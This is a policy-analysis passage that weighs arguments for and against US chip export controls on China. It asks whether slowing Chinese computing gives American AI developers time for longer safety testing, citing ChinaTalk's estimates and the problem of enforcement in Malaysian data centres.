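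Supporters of export controls can argue that a leader needs a lead before it can safely slow down. If the November rule stopped half of China's rented computing power, ChinaTalk's estimate implies a delay of more than five months. American developers could spend that time testing their systems without letting China overtake them. If powerful systems are much harder to make safe, limiting the laggard's computing power could also reduce the danger directly. Washington could later offer to relax the controls in exchange for inspections. Trump has suggested allowing sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones exist, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Such a policy might preserve a lead without forcing China to become fully self-sufficient.

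One argument against controls is that nothing obliges the United States to spend the extra time on safety. Trump has said the country will not slow down, and its companies would still be racing one another. The controls also make China more hostile and more determined to build its own chips. Once China can make them, Washington loses its leverage and much of its ability to track China's computing power. ChinaTalk also asks whether Chinese developers will try harder to steal American model weights. If both sides expect the lead to be temporary, that may encourage the leader to move faster while it is still ahead.

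The controls' effect depends heavily on enforcement, which accounts for about half the spread in ChinaTalk's estimates. A company that runs two of the largest sites in Malaysia earns 69 per cent of its revenue from a customer that is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. If officials interpret the rule's exemption for recommendation systems generously, the controls may annoy China without delaying it much.

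Even strictly enforced export controls would help only if the most dangerous systems arrived before Chinese factories could replace American chips. A chip shortage would probably reduce the danger if Chinese developers responded by training smaller models, but would increase it if they cut safety tests.

The most useful evidence would be how American developers behave when their lead grows. If they test new models for longer when Chinese competitors fall back, the controls are giving them time for safety. If they release models just as quickly, or use the time to train larger ones, the controls are only extending their lead. Amodei and Altman said in the autumn of 2026 that their companies had slowed development, but their statements don't show whether the American lead made the slowdown possible. Outside evaluators could help settle this by publishing how long each major model was tested,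 so that researchers could compare testing times with the size of the lead.
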